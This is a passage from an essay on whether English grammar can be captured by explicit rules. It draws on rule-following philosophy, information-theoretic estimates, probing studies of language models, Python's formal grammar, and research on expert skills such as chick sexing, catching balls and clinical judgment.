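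According to the solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, we credit people with understanding "plus" because their answers agree with the community's, and we can't explain that agreement by saying that they all grasped the same rule first. Agreement would then be part of what makes it possible to talk of correct answers, rather than evidence for an underlying pattern.

Tsu uses a similar example, "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined by today and to things that look blue if first examined later. A person could use the word consistently even though the things it applies to don't look alike, so consistent use doesn't prove a natural similarity. But "quus" and "grue" both have definitions of only a line or two. They show that people might be following an unexpected pattern, but not that people can go on consistently without any pattern.

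### Rules for words

Dancy extended his doubts about principles to the meanings of words. Many philosophers think that a word has its meaning because a rule determines how to use it. Dancy replied that speakers constantly use words in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and that no finite statement can capture what they know about a word. Whiting (2007) defends rules of meaning in *Defending Semantic Generalism*. He mentions in a note that the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, if it works, would presumably support such rules too, but he doesn't rely on it.

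One of Whiting's examples is the rule that we should apply "bachelor" only to unmarried adult men. The Pope is an unmarried adult man, but it seems wrong to call him a bachelor. Whiting suggests adding that a bachelor must be eligible. There may be further exceptions, but a list of failed rules doesn't show that no rule exists. To show that, Dancy would need an argument that no additions could ever be enough.

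A harder example is "stool", which we might define as a piece of furniture without a back, designed for sitting on. Suppose someone uses one foot to roll a log up to a campfire, then sits on it. Whether the log is a stool depends on whether rolling it there counts as designing it, and the definition doesn't settle that. Any rule about what counts as designing will raise the same kind of question. Whiting answers that a rule only has to give the conditions under which a word applies, and doesn't also have to settle when those conditions hold. He concludes that Dancy has given no decisive reason to reject rules of meaning.

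This defence works by requiring less of rules. The rule for "stool" doesn't determine whether the log is a stool, so it doesn't provide a rule-based account. Whiting accepts that a room may be tidy by the standards of a teenager's bedroom while an identical room in an expensive hotel is not. The rule that tidy things are neat and uncluttered holds in both places, but only someone who already knows what is expected of each room can apply it.

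Bergqvist (2009), in *Semantic Particularism and Linguistic Competence*, agrees with Dancy. She thinks that a competent speaker can recognise which new uses of a word are reasonable without needing to know any fixed meaning. Her example is the word "substance" in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein used it in a new sense, but readers can work out what he was trying to convey from the rest of the book. Dictionaries can describe how people have used a word so far, and this past use shapes what we expect from the word, but she denies that it determines what the word will mean in each new context.

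Bergqvist argues that the range of things a word can contribute to a sentence has no limit and therefore no definite number of members, so no finite list can fully specify it. But finite rules can specify something that no finite list contains, as the seven-rule grammar in the first section did. She would have to show that a word's possible uses follow no rule, not just that they are unlimited. Her argument from context is better, because people must still judge whether even a carefully formulated rule's conditions hold. She admits that she sees no principled way to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

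Her view leaves more room for rules of grammar than for rules of meaning. She says particularists can accept that syntactic rules specify which kinds of expression can combine into sentences. Even if she is right about meaning, the rule that "the" comes before its noun is unaffected. Other parts of grammar may be harder to separate from meaning. For example, if "eat" can drop its object because of what it means, doubts about rules of meaning would apply there too.

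### Why most rules have no short statement

Jade needs a list of two items, but English would need a vastly longer one. So we also need to ask how much shorter a statement of a pattern could be than a list.

Imagine a language with four words, in which every string is exactly ten words long. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings. Since two binary digits, or bits, are enough to pick out one of the four words, each string takes 20 bits. A rule for this language says yes or no to every string, so we can write any rule as a table of 1,048,576 bits, or about forty pages of print. To see how many of these rules have a noticeably shorter description, let n stand for 1,048,576:

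1. Each of the n strings can be good or bad, so there are 2ⁿ possible rules.
2. A description more than ten bits shorter than the table has at most n − 11 bits.
3. The number of sequences with at most n − 11 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, which adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.
4. Each sequence describes at most one rule, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ rules have such a description. That is fewer than 1 in 1,024.

A cleverer notation may shorten the description of some rules, but every notation has the same number of short sequences, so nearly all rules for this language have no description much shorter than the full table. An engineer could toss a coin for each string and store the results in a machine. The machine would then judge every string by the resulting rule without error, but its behavior would almost certainly have no compact description. Having an exact ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a compact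 description of it exists.

### Describing an ability by how someone learned it

The machine didn't learn its rule, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that learning makes a difference. Suppose we tell a learner whether each of 1,000 strings is good. Then 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules fit what we said, and any new string is good under exactly half of them. This is a numerical version of Kripke's puzzle. A learner with no preference among these rules can only guess, so one who does better must have started with a tendency to expect some rules rather than others. Learners who agree about new strings probably share such tendencies.

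A learned ability can't be more complicated than the learner's starting state and experience combined, because together they describe it. Suppose a program for learning this language takes up 100,000 bits. Each example takes 20 bits for the string and one for the verdict, so a thousand examples take 21,000 bits. Anyone with these 121,000 bits can run the program on the examples and then get its verdict on any string. The bits are therefore an exact description of the learned ability, about a ninth as long as a table of verdicts on all 20-bit strings. If the program makes random choices as it learns, the description must include those too.

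The same reasoning applies to a child. If English has 40,000 words, there are about 10⁹² strings of twenty words, so a table of which ones are grammatical would need about 10⁹² bits. A good video of everything a person sees and hears in eighteen years would take fewer than 10¹⁶ bits. Even recording the position of every atom in the child's body at birth would take fewer than 10³⁰. Other influences on her growth and any random events in her brain would add more, but the total would still be a minute fraction of the table.

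So if a computer can calculate what brains do, the assumption about physics discussed in the last section, then each speaker's responses have a compact description, which is more than the philosophical argument alone establishes. But that description is a simulation of the speaker growing up. The video alone would fill tens of millions of books of the size that Chapman allows, and reading the description would not teach anyone which verbs need an object. It would also include the speaker's mistakes, so it doesn't meet Kripke's demand for a fact about which answers are correct.

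We have some reason to hope for a much shorter description. People grow up hearing different sentences but agree about most clear cases, so most of what any one child hears can't affect those judgments, and a description could leave it out. But we can't calculate how much would remain, and mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description for every possible input. So linguists who fail to find a compact grammar may never know whether one exists.

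### One and a half megabytes

In 2019 the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi tried to estimate how much a person has to learn in order to know English. Their best guess was about 12.5 million bits, or roughly 1.5 megabytes, which is about the size of one photograph on a phone:

| What the speaker learns | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| How each word sounds | 400,000 |
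| What each word means | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Syntax | 697 |

The total could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and almost all of that uncertainty is about the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words. They treated each meaning as a location in a space with many dimensions, and estimated how precisely a speaker needs to know that location. This gave about 300 bits a word, but the result depends heavily on the number of dimensions and the precision needed. For syntax, they estimated how much information it takes to pick out the correct structures of example sentences from the logically possible ones.

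The figure for syntax, 697 bits, seems too small to be the size of a grammar. At eight bits a character, it is 87 characters, about one short sentence. Recording which of Buskin's 972 verbs can drop their objects would alone take about 560 bits without clues from their meanings or use. The English Resource Grammar assigns words to 1,400 types, and recording the type of each of its 40,000 words could take up to 420,000 bits. Rare constructions, of which Sampson found many, would add more.

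Mollica and Piantadosi could reply that facts about particular verbs should be counted with the words. That would hardly affect their total, since 420,000 bits is only about 3 per cent of it. But then their small figure for syntax wouldn't show that English has few rules, because much of what a grammarian has to write down would be counted elsewhere.

Their estimate also measures what a person has to learn, not the length of a full description. Choosing one book from a library of a million takes 20 bits, but nobody could fit the book into 20 bits. Similarly, a learner who starts with a limited range of possible grammars needs only enough information to choose among them. A reader using the result would also need a description of that range, and how much children start with is one of the most disputed questions in linguistics.

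Even if the whole description did come to 12.5 million bits, a person might be unable to use it. At 3,000 characters a page, it would fill about 520 pages, less than a third of the length of the *Cambridge Grammar* and well within Chapman's limit. But the shortest description of something has no repetition left in it, because removing repetition makes a description shorter, so its pages would look like random characters. To make them readable, someone would have to find out what the characters meant and then put back headings, examples and explanations.

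## What do language models show about grammar and rules?

Unreadable files that contain a command of English exist outside thought experiments. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, consists of a short program and about a billion numbers. The numbers take up more than two gigabytes, enough to fill well over a hundred of Chapman's ten-kilogram books. Much of what they store, such as facts about France, has nothing to do with grammar.

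These numbers start out random, and nobody programs in grammatical categories such as "noun". The model works through trillions of words of text, predicting each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The training program keeps adjusting the numbers slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable.

Language models are directly relevant to whether an ability needs rules, because they write text that is almost always grammatical although no one wrote a grammar into them. Researchers can also inspect a model completely, which they can't do with a brain. They can read every number in it, run it a thousand times on the same sentence, or change a single number and see what happens.

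### Rang, wrung and membled

Researchers first had this argument about a much smaller ability, forming the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network took in the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. When they added 410 more, most of which take "-ed", the network began putting "-ed" on irregular verbs it had previously got right. With further training it recovered. Children often go through similar stages, and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a learner can behave as if it knew a rule while containing only connections of different strengths.

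In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long criticism of the network, pointing out that the errors appeared just when the researchers suddenly added many regular verbs to its training. Children's vocabularies show no such sudden change. The network represented only the sounds of verbs, so it couldn't produce both "rang" for "ring" and "wrung" for "wring". It also made errors that children don't make, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince held that speakers use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

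Some of these faults were specific to that network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern one, which gave the right form for nearly all the regular verbs that weren't in its training data. But a year later Maria Corkery and colleagues tested the same design on invented verbs, where people hesitate between forms like "splinged" and "splung". An older model built from rules matched people's answers better.

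The dispute was about operative rules. Whichever side was right, a learner can form the English past tense from a rule book by adding "-ed" unless the verb is one of about 180 listed exceptions.

### Testing models with pairs of sentences

Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical also tests how well it handles questions about language. Researchers more often use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single respect, making one of them ungrammatical, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A language model gives every string a probability, which is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

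The standard English collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of a thousand pairs each. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, report scores on it for six models with between one and nine billion numbers. A coin would get 50 per cent:

| What the pairs test | An example of this kind | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns such as "themselves" | The cats licked themselves / itself | 98–99% |
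| Agreement within a noun phrase | these apples / these apple | 91–93% |
| Agreement of subject and verb | The child eats / The child eat | 79–88% |
| What a verb requires or allows | The child ate / The child devoured | 65–73% |
| Limits on forming questions | Whose hat did she wear? / Whose did she wear hat? | 64–72% |

The models did best on simple agreement and much worse on the kind of contrast this report began with. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of tests that covers 101 languages but only subject-verb agreement, which current models already handle well. The exact scores depend on the method. Wang and colleagues averaged over the words of a sentence so that long sentences wouldn't score lower just for being long, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which presents a similar test for Romanian, notes that such adjustments can change results.

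People don't always agree with the official answers either. In a check of BLiMP that collected 20 human judgments for each of a sample of pairs, a majority agreed with the label for 96.4 per cent of the pairs, but only 88.6 per cent of the individual judgments did. A model that scored 100 per cent would therefore agree with the grammarians who designed the test more often than ordinary speakers do. Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers would like language models to check the labels instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that these models belong to the same family as the models the test is meant to examine.

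A model can appear to disagree with speakers because of the labels used to score its answers. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues compared models' answers with fixed labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and the models did badly. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then compared models' probabilities with the judgments of Dentella's human participants. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) points out that the two matched closely.

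Other disagreements are harder to explain away. Most English speakers accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would rate "Sue" as more probable than "loves" after the words "Who did you say that". Seven overwhelmingly favoured "loves". The exception was a Llama model trained on about nine trillion words and pieces of words, which the researchers equate with more than 800,000 years of hearing people talk. The same seven also failed on two kinds of more complicated question.

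These tests may be harsher than they look. Any particular name is rare, so a model could expect some subject after "that" and still give "Sue" a lower probability than "loves". The researchers also count "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" as ungrammatical, but some readers will probably accept it, taking "who John's talking to" to mean the person he is talking to. The researchers acknowledge that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle sentences like the one about Sue.

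Minimal pairs also make the task easier in one way, because the two sentences share most of their words and meaning. For a good and a bad sentence picked at random from BLiMP, the six models that Wang and colleagues tested gave the good one a higher probability only 58 to 62 per cent of the time. Probability also depends on things besides grammar, such as rare words and unlikely events, and in unrelated sentences these often outweigh the grammatical difference.

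### Looking for grammaticality inside a model

Katzir, who co-wrote the study with the Sue sentences, argued in 2023 that language models do not distinguish at all between what is grammatical and what is likely. The models output only probabilities, but the calculations that produce those probabilities could still distinguish the two. Two studies in 2026 looked for such a distinction.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and made a corrupted copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. An insertion might turn "They had to do it" into "They had to Krenz do it". They then ran the sentences through a model, which represents what it has read by the end of each sentence as a list of a few thousand numbers. They trained a probe, a simple program that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight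 and adds up the results to give a score. Training set only the probe's weights and left the model unchanged.

They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written to illustrate points of grammar. The figures show how often a randomly chosen good sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one:

| Collection of sentences | Using probability | Using the probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 58–62% | 71–79% |
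| CoLA, examples from linguistics textbooks | 63–69% | 75–82% |
| SyntaxGym, sentences that test particular constructions | 52–54% | 58–69% |

The improvement is impressive because few of the linguists' bad sentences look like the scrambled text the probe had learned from. The probe was also worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", so it wasn't simply detecting oddness. A probe trained only on English generally did better than probability in six other languages too, though for the smallest model the advantage was often tiny. But it remained unreliable on some parts of English grammar. On pairs involving quantifiers such as "every" and "at least", mixing up the good and bad sentences brought its score down to between 63 and 70 per cent.

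Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models:

1. Run a sample of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the model and collect its list of numbers for each.
2. Average the lists for the grammatical sentences, and separately for the ungrammatical ones.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from "ungrammatical" towards "grammatical".
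4. Classify a new sentence by how far its own list lies in that direction.

They built the probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. To succeed on a set, it only had to be reliably better, by at least five percentage points, than a probe trained with shuffled labels. It succeeded on 13 per cent of the sets in the smallest model and 94 per cent in the most successful one. In the five models they chose for tests on other languages, the successful probes classified about two-thirds of English sentences correctly, when guessing would get half.

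Li and Kim tried to rule out other explanations. In one test they trained probes on a sample chosen so that the grammatical sentences were improbable and the ungrammatical ones probable. Probes that measured probability should then have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any one model. They also trained probes on one type of error and tested them on others. Across 40 of the BLiMP sets, about 56 per cent of these combinations succeeded, compared with about 11 per cent when they used a grammar probe to detect other problems, such as implausible events or false statements. Probes trained on English worked nearly as often in other languages in the Llama models, but much less often in two of the other models.

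These studies make it hard to argue that models entirely lack the distinction, and Ziv and colleagues had allowed that researchers might eventually find it in them. But the studies don't give us the rules. A probe's score can show that something is wrong with a sentence without showing how grammar works. One direction serves for many kinds of error, so "The cats licked itself" and "these apple" produce the same signal, which makes the direction less informative about rules. Li and Kim write that the mechanism that places a sentence on one side or the other "remains unknown".

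A model, a probe and a pass mark together form an exact procedure that classifies every string it can process. The procedure therefore mechanically describes some set of strings, but that set isn't English, because the procedure gets far too many sentences wrong. The probes also can't show whether English has a sharp boundary, because the researchers had already labeled the strings "good" or "bad".

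### Constructions instead of rules

Weissweiler and colleagues think people who look for rules in language models are looking for the wrong thing. In their view, speakers know hundreds of thousands of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a use. Words, idioms and patterns with open slots are all constructions. One of their examples is "X is the new Y", as in "Orange is the new black". Speakers can make new instances, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but they can't put just any nouns in the slots. "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, because X has to play the part in the culture that Y used to play.

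Weissweiler and colleagues contrast constructions with rules, by which they mean general patterns that apply to any word of the right category, regardless of context or frequency. Such rules allow sentences that no one would say, like "Explain him the problem". Constructions influence one another, and speakers extend them to cases that resemble familiar ones. Someone can say "three rest stops ago" because "ago" makes the listener treat the rest stops as a measure of time. Language models also learn many such flexible patterns, so Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that the models' failures to follow strict rules may sometimes count in their favour.

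Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every instance of a rare construction, like "a beautiful five days", from a model's training text. The model still learned something about it, apparently from related constructions that remained, which supports the idea that learning one pattern can help a model learn another.

This describes a great deal of English well, and it fits Gross's finding that no two French verbs behave alike. But it counts against a narrower idea of rules than the one at issue here. If someone could state exactly what may fill each slot, a list of 300,000 constructions would be a rule-based account, though one far too long to learn from. Weissweiler and colleagues also accept that some constructions work just like rules. Their view is a problem for a rule-based account only if the limits of the slots can't be stated exactly. "X must play the part that Y used to play" isn't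 exact, but it was written for human readers, and an exact condition may still exist.

### Are models theories of the speaker?

In 2023 Piantadosi, whose estimate of 1.5 megabytes came up earlier, drew the more combative conclusion that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, quotes his claim that the models' success is "a failure for generative theories" because it goes against nearly all of their principles.

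In 1957 Chomsky claimed that any statistical model would rule out "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" on identical grounds, because neither had ever occurred in English. Hao points out that most language models give the first a higher probability. But she thinks Chomsky's deeper point was that nobody can generalise from old sentences to new ones without some principle for doing so. Language models also have such principles, in their design and training, so Chomsky and his critics agree on this point more than they seem to.

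Katzir replied to Piantadosi that a language model is a poor theory of a human speaker, however well it writes. Ziv and colleagues summarise the case under three headings:

- Speakers who get lost in sentences like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog do better with more time or a pencil. Katzir and his colleagues see no reason to think that models have a similar gap between competence and performance.
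- Speakers can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but incorrect. Models provide only likelihoods.
- Children learn from far less text. By the researchers' reckoning, GPT-2, a model from 2019, read as much as a person would hear in 730 years. Children also seem to favour certain generalisations, and nothing about models explains why human languages share so many features.

The probes weaken the second of these points. The first may also be weaker now, since many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is something like using a pencil. The third is the strongest, because even if a model came to speak exactly as we do, the way it learned would be little evidence of how a child learns.

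Hao adds that the two sides mean different things by knowing a language. A generative linguist wants to know whether a speaker judges a string to be wrong. A model can pass a minimal-pair test by rating one string less likely than the other, without classifying either as wrong. It could therefore pass every such test without distinguishing strings that belong to English from strings that don't.

This argument is about how people learn language and what they have in their heads, so it doesn't settle whether English has a complete set of rules. English could have one even if Piantadosi is right that children need no inborn grammar, and it could lack one even if Katzir is right that models tell us little about speakers.

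### Exact rules in a graded network

In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) argues that linguists don't have to choose between rules and networks. He and several colleagues trained a network on many invented languages that fit a generative theory of how languages build syllables. The network then needed only 100 examples to learn the syllable patterns of a new language, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. Their network also handled words longer than any it had seen.

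The trained network could still learn kinds of language that are impossible under the theory, but it needed far more examples. McCoy suggests that we can describe one system at two levels, as the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. Everything is a matter of degree at the level of the network, but the system follows the theory's exact rules at a more abstract level. McCoy raises the possibility that ordinary language models already follow parts of a generative theory in this way, although nobody built the theory into them.

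The experiment shows that an exact theory can describe a system of graded connections well. It doesn't show that English has such a theory, because McCoy and his colleagues started with their theory and trained the network to fit it. The theory is also only approximately true of the network, because the network can learn languages that the theory forbids. Smolensky described this situation, in which laws hold exactly for the units but only roughly for anything larger.

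### A language with a complete rule book

Python is a programming language, and unlike English it has a complete published grammar. The grammar runs to roughly a thousand lines, and people can read and apply it. In simplified form, two of its rules are:

- IfStatement → if Expression : Block
- IfStatement → if Expression : Block else : Block

Before running a Python program, the computer checks it against the grammar and a few further rules. A program that begins with `if x == 5:` can pass, but one that begins with `if x = 5:` fails, because `x = 5` isn't the kind of expression that `if` requires. For any version of Python, every string of characters either passes or fails.

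Language models learned to write Python the same way they learned to write English, by predicting the next piece of text in a vast number of examples. They now write long programs that rarely contain grammatical errors. Their training text did include manuals that state the rules, but a network can learn much of a language's grammar without them. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy trained a small network on the source code of Linux, which is mostly written in the programming language C. The network produced meaningless code with most of the brackets and semicolons in the right places.

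An ability can have a complete set of rules even if a system learned it from examples and exercises it without any rules we can find in the system. Python has an exact grammar, but a researcher who had never heard of it and studied only a model that writes Python would find billions of numbers and no list of rules. A probe might let her detect a signal for "acceptable Python" (Wang and colleagues think it likely that models encode something like this for formal languages, though they haven't tested it), but she couldn't learn from that signal that a colon comes after the condition in an "if" statement. She might wrongly conclude that Python has no exact rules, and it would be no safer to draw the same conclusion about English from studying a language model.

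Python has an exact grammar, but English may not, even though language models learn to write both from examples. People wrote Python's grammar first, and the examples that models learn from are correct because they conform to it. Speakers' brains may likewise contain an exact grammar of English, whose output models have learned to imitate. Or speakers may have learned much as models do, with no exact grammar behind the examples. We should expect a model to write good English in either case.

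Some evidence suggests that programming languages and natural languages differ in kind. Weissweiler and colleagues note that programming languages are unambiguous by design, and that each slot in a rule accepts anything of the right type. They also cite findings that adding code to a model's training text improves its performance on logic and mathematics but can harm it on some natural-language tasks, including one on the English passive. This harm is only weak evidence about rules, since a model could do worse simply because it was trained on less English.

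We can learn something about English from language models that we can't learn from Python. The models handle new English sentences well, and what they have learned fits into a few gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space needed to list all the sentences they could write. So a great deal of English has a compact description, even if nobody can read it and it gets some of the grammar wrong. Unlike the argument from a simulated childhood in the last section, this argument doesn't depend on whether a computer can calculate what brains do.

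Unlike Python, English still has no official grammar that determines which expressions are correct. In 2019, a new version of Python introduced the symbol `:=`, which lets a programmer name a value in the middle of an expression. Hardly any existing program used it, and a model trained only on older code could reasonably have classified it as an error. But it was correct from the day of the release because the new grammar allowed it. In English, "whatever" became a complete reply because people started using it that way, since there was no official grammar to permit it first.

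## Have other unexplained abilities been turned into stated rules?

None of the arguments so far guarantees that English has a readable set of rules, but experience with other abilities could still be a reason to expect one. Some seemed impossible to explain until researchers studied them closely and found fairly simple rules. If that usually happens, it will probably happen with grammar too. The strength of this argument depends on how complete those rules were and how researchers chose the abilities they studied.

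### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as they hatch, about a month before the sexes start to look different from the outside. Professional sexers turn out the chick's vent, look at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and identify the sex correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases sexers claim to have no idea how they decide.

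*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) gives a rule for telling male chicks from female ones. The male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves inwards. The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find this difference in a set of published pictures. He and Margaret Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw the difference, and Carlson agreed that they had found it.

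They then showed 18 of these pictures to students and staff who knew nothing about chicks. One group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead. The sheet compared the male's bead to a ball or a watermelon, and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flat. This group's accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. A group that took the test twice without instructions fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent. After the instructions, the novices tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that professionals rely on the bead's shape too.

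The instructed novices were still far from ready for the job. The pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and the professionals couldn't squeeze the bead to see it better, as they do with a live chick. If we weight the pictures by how common each type is, the novices would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with 90 per cent accuracy would have lost $2.60 on every hundred chicks.

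The professional sexers estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and several years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers have to recognise many of these individually because they don't visibly show the simple difference in shape.

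The study therefore produced a usable rule for the common cases, but not a complete account. English grammar looks similar, with a few broad rules that cover much of it and many other constructions that have to be described one at a time. The sexers' skill was also less mysterious than its reputation suggests, since some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

### Running to catch a ball

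In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how a fielder could tell whether to run forwards or back for a ball coming straight towards them. Suppose the ball approaches at 20 metres a second and comes back down to eye level after three seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above eye level at time t, and its distance from a fielder standing where it will come down, are:

- height = ½ × 9.8 × t × (3 − t)
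- distance = 20 × (3 − t)

Dividing the height by the distance gives the steepness of the fielder's gaze. The two brackets cancel, so the steepness is 0.245 × t, which rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is standing in the wrong place, the brackets don't cancel and the rate changes:

| Where the fielder is standing | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
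| 10 metres too far back | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.33 | 0.98 | ball directly overhead |

A fielder can therefore run forwards when the rise in steepness slows and backwards when it speeds up, without working out where the ball will land. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed so that the steepness rose at a nearly constant rate.

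Fielders don't know they do this. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought they were better than average at ball games how they decide which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who was trying to work out the answer on the spot. Many of the others said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, which someone facing the ball can't see.

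In a later experiment, nine people caught balls and then immediately chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. When they caught a ball at eye level, their angle of gaze rose throughout the flight, but more and more slowly. Only one person picked that description, and two said that their gaze had dropped sharply at the end. This is surprising, because people can normally tell whether they are looking up or down. The result also shows that researchers can find a better rule even when a skilled person can't state one or is confident in a wrong one.

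Researchers still disagree about whether fielders use Chapman's rule. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that fielders use their knowledge of gravity and the ball's size to predict where and when it will land. Under normal gravity, this theory predicts almost the same movements as a version of Chapman's rule that also covers sideways running. To test the two against each other, the researchers had people chase balls in virtual reality, where gravity could be made 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Only the predictive theory reproduced the changes in the runners' paths, even when the researchers gave the other rule more room to adjust.

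The study is unlikely to end the dispute, because it analysed only 11 people and the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. But it shows how a rule can fit a skill under every ordinary condition without guiding it. Chapman's rule also covers only part of the skill. As Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, it doesn't explain, for example, how a fielder judges whether a ball is catchable.

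### Formulas that beat the psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried to capture expert judgment in a formula. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to find the weights.

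He then compared the psychologists and their formulas with the actual diagnoses. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
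| Formula built using actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 86 per cent of cases. Goldberg explained that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they rate the same scores differently on different days. The formula keeps the general tendency of their judgments without these fluctuations. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the fluctuations, and a formula fitted to the average did no better than the average.

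The formula at the bottom of the table is simpler still, adding three of the scores and subtracting two others. Formulas based on known outcomes have often done well in such comparisons. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a 1954 review that had already found them better than clinicians' intuition.

These formulas are short and anyone can use them, but they don't show how the psychologists reached their judgments. The psychologists believed they were looking for patterns among the scores, not adding them up. Adding scores can give nearly the same results as many other methods. For example, an examiner might pass only students who do well in both of two papers. The total mark will predict most of her decisions, because students with high totals have usually done well in both, but she never adds the marks. Goldberg thought researchers had probably been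 wrong to use such formulas as explanations. He also cited an experiment in which people learned to judge coloured shapes by a rule that didn't simply add up the shapes' features. A formula that did add them, fitted to one person's answers, was more accurate than that person.

The formulas in Goldberg's study don't reproduce the psychologists' behaviour exactly. Their correlation with the ratings they were fitted to averaged 0.77. The study therefore provides a tool that did slightly better than the psychologists at the same job, but not a full description of what they did or the rules they were using.

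Grammar can't have that sort of success. A formula can diagnose patients more accurately than a psychologist because the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on the psychologist's opinion. A grammar can correct speakers' slips, but it can't be right about English if all speakers disagree with it after careful thought.

### A network that adds by turning

The most fully recovered procedure comes from a small neural network that learned to add numbers as if they were hours on a clock, but with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37.

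In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published their analysis of a network they had trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of this kind. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did no better than chance on the others. They kept training it, and much later its accuracy on the other sums rose quite suddenly from chance to nearly perfect. It had first memorised the answers and then learned a method that worked for sums it had never seen.

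To find the method, the researchers examined the numbers inside the network. They found that it placed the 113 numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles. We can follow 100 + 50 on the simplest such circle, where each step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees:

1. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are 0.75 and −0.66 for 100, and −0.94 and 0.35 for 50.
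2. A formula from school trigonometry gives the cosine of the combined angle: 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35, or about −0.47. A similar formula gives its sine, which is about 0.88.
3. These are the cosine and sine of 117.9 degrees, which is where 37 lies on the circle.
4. The network gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined angle. For 37 the angle is zero and the score is 1.

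On this circle 38 would score 0.998, so a small error could easily lead to the wrong answer. The network avoided this problem by using five circles on which neighbouring numbers are much further apart. On one of them, each number is 41 of these small steps from the next. If we add the scores from all five circles with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

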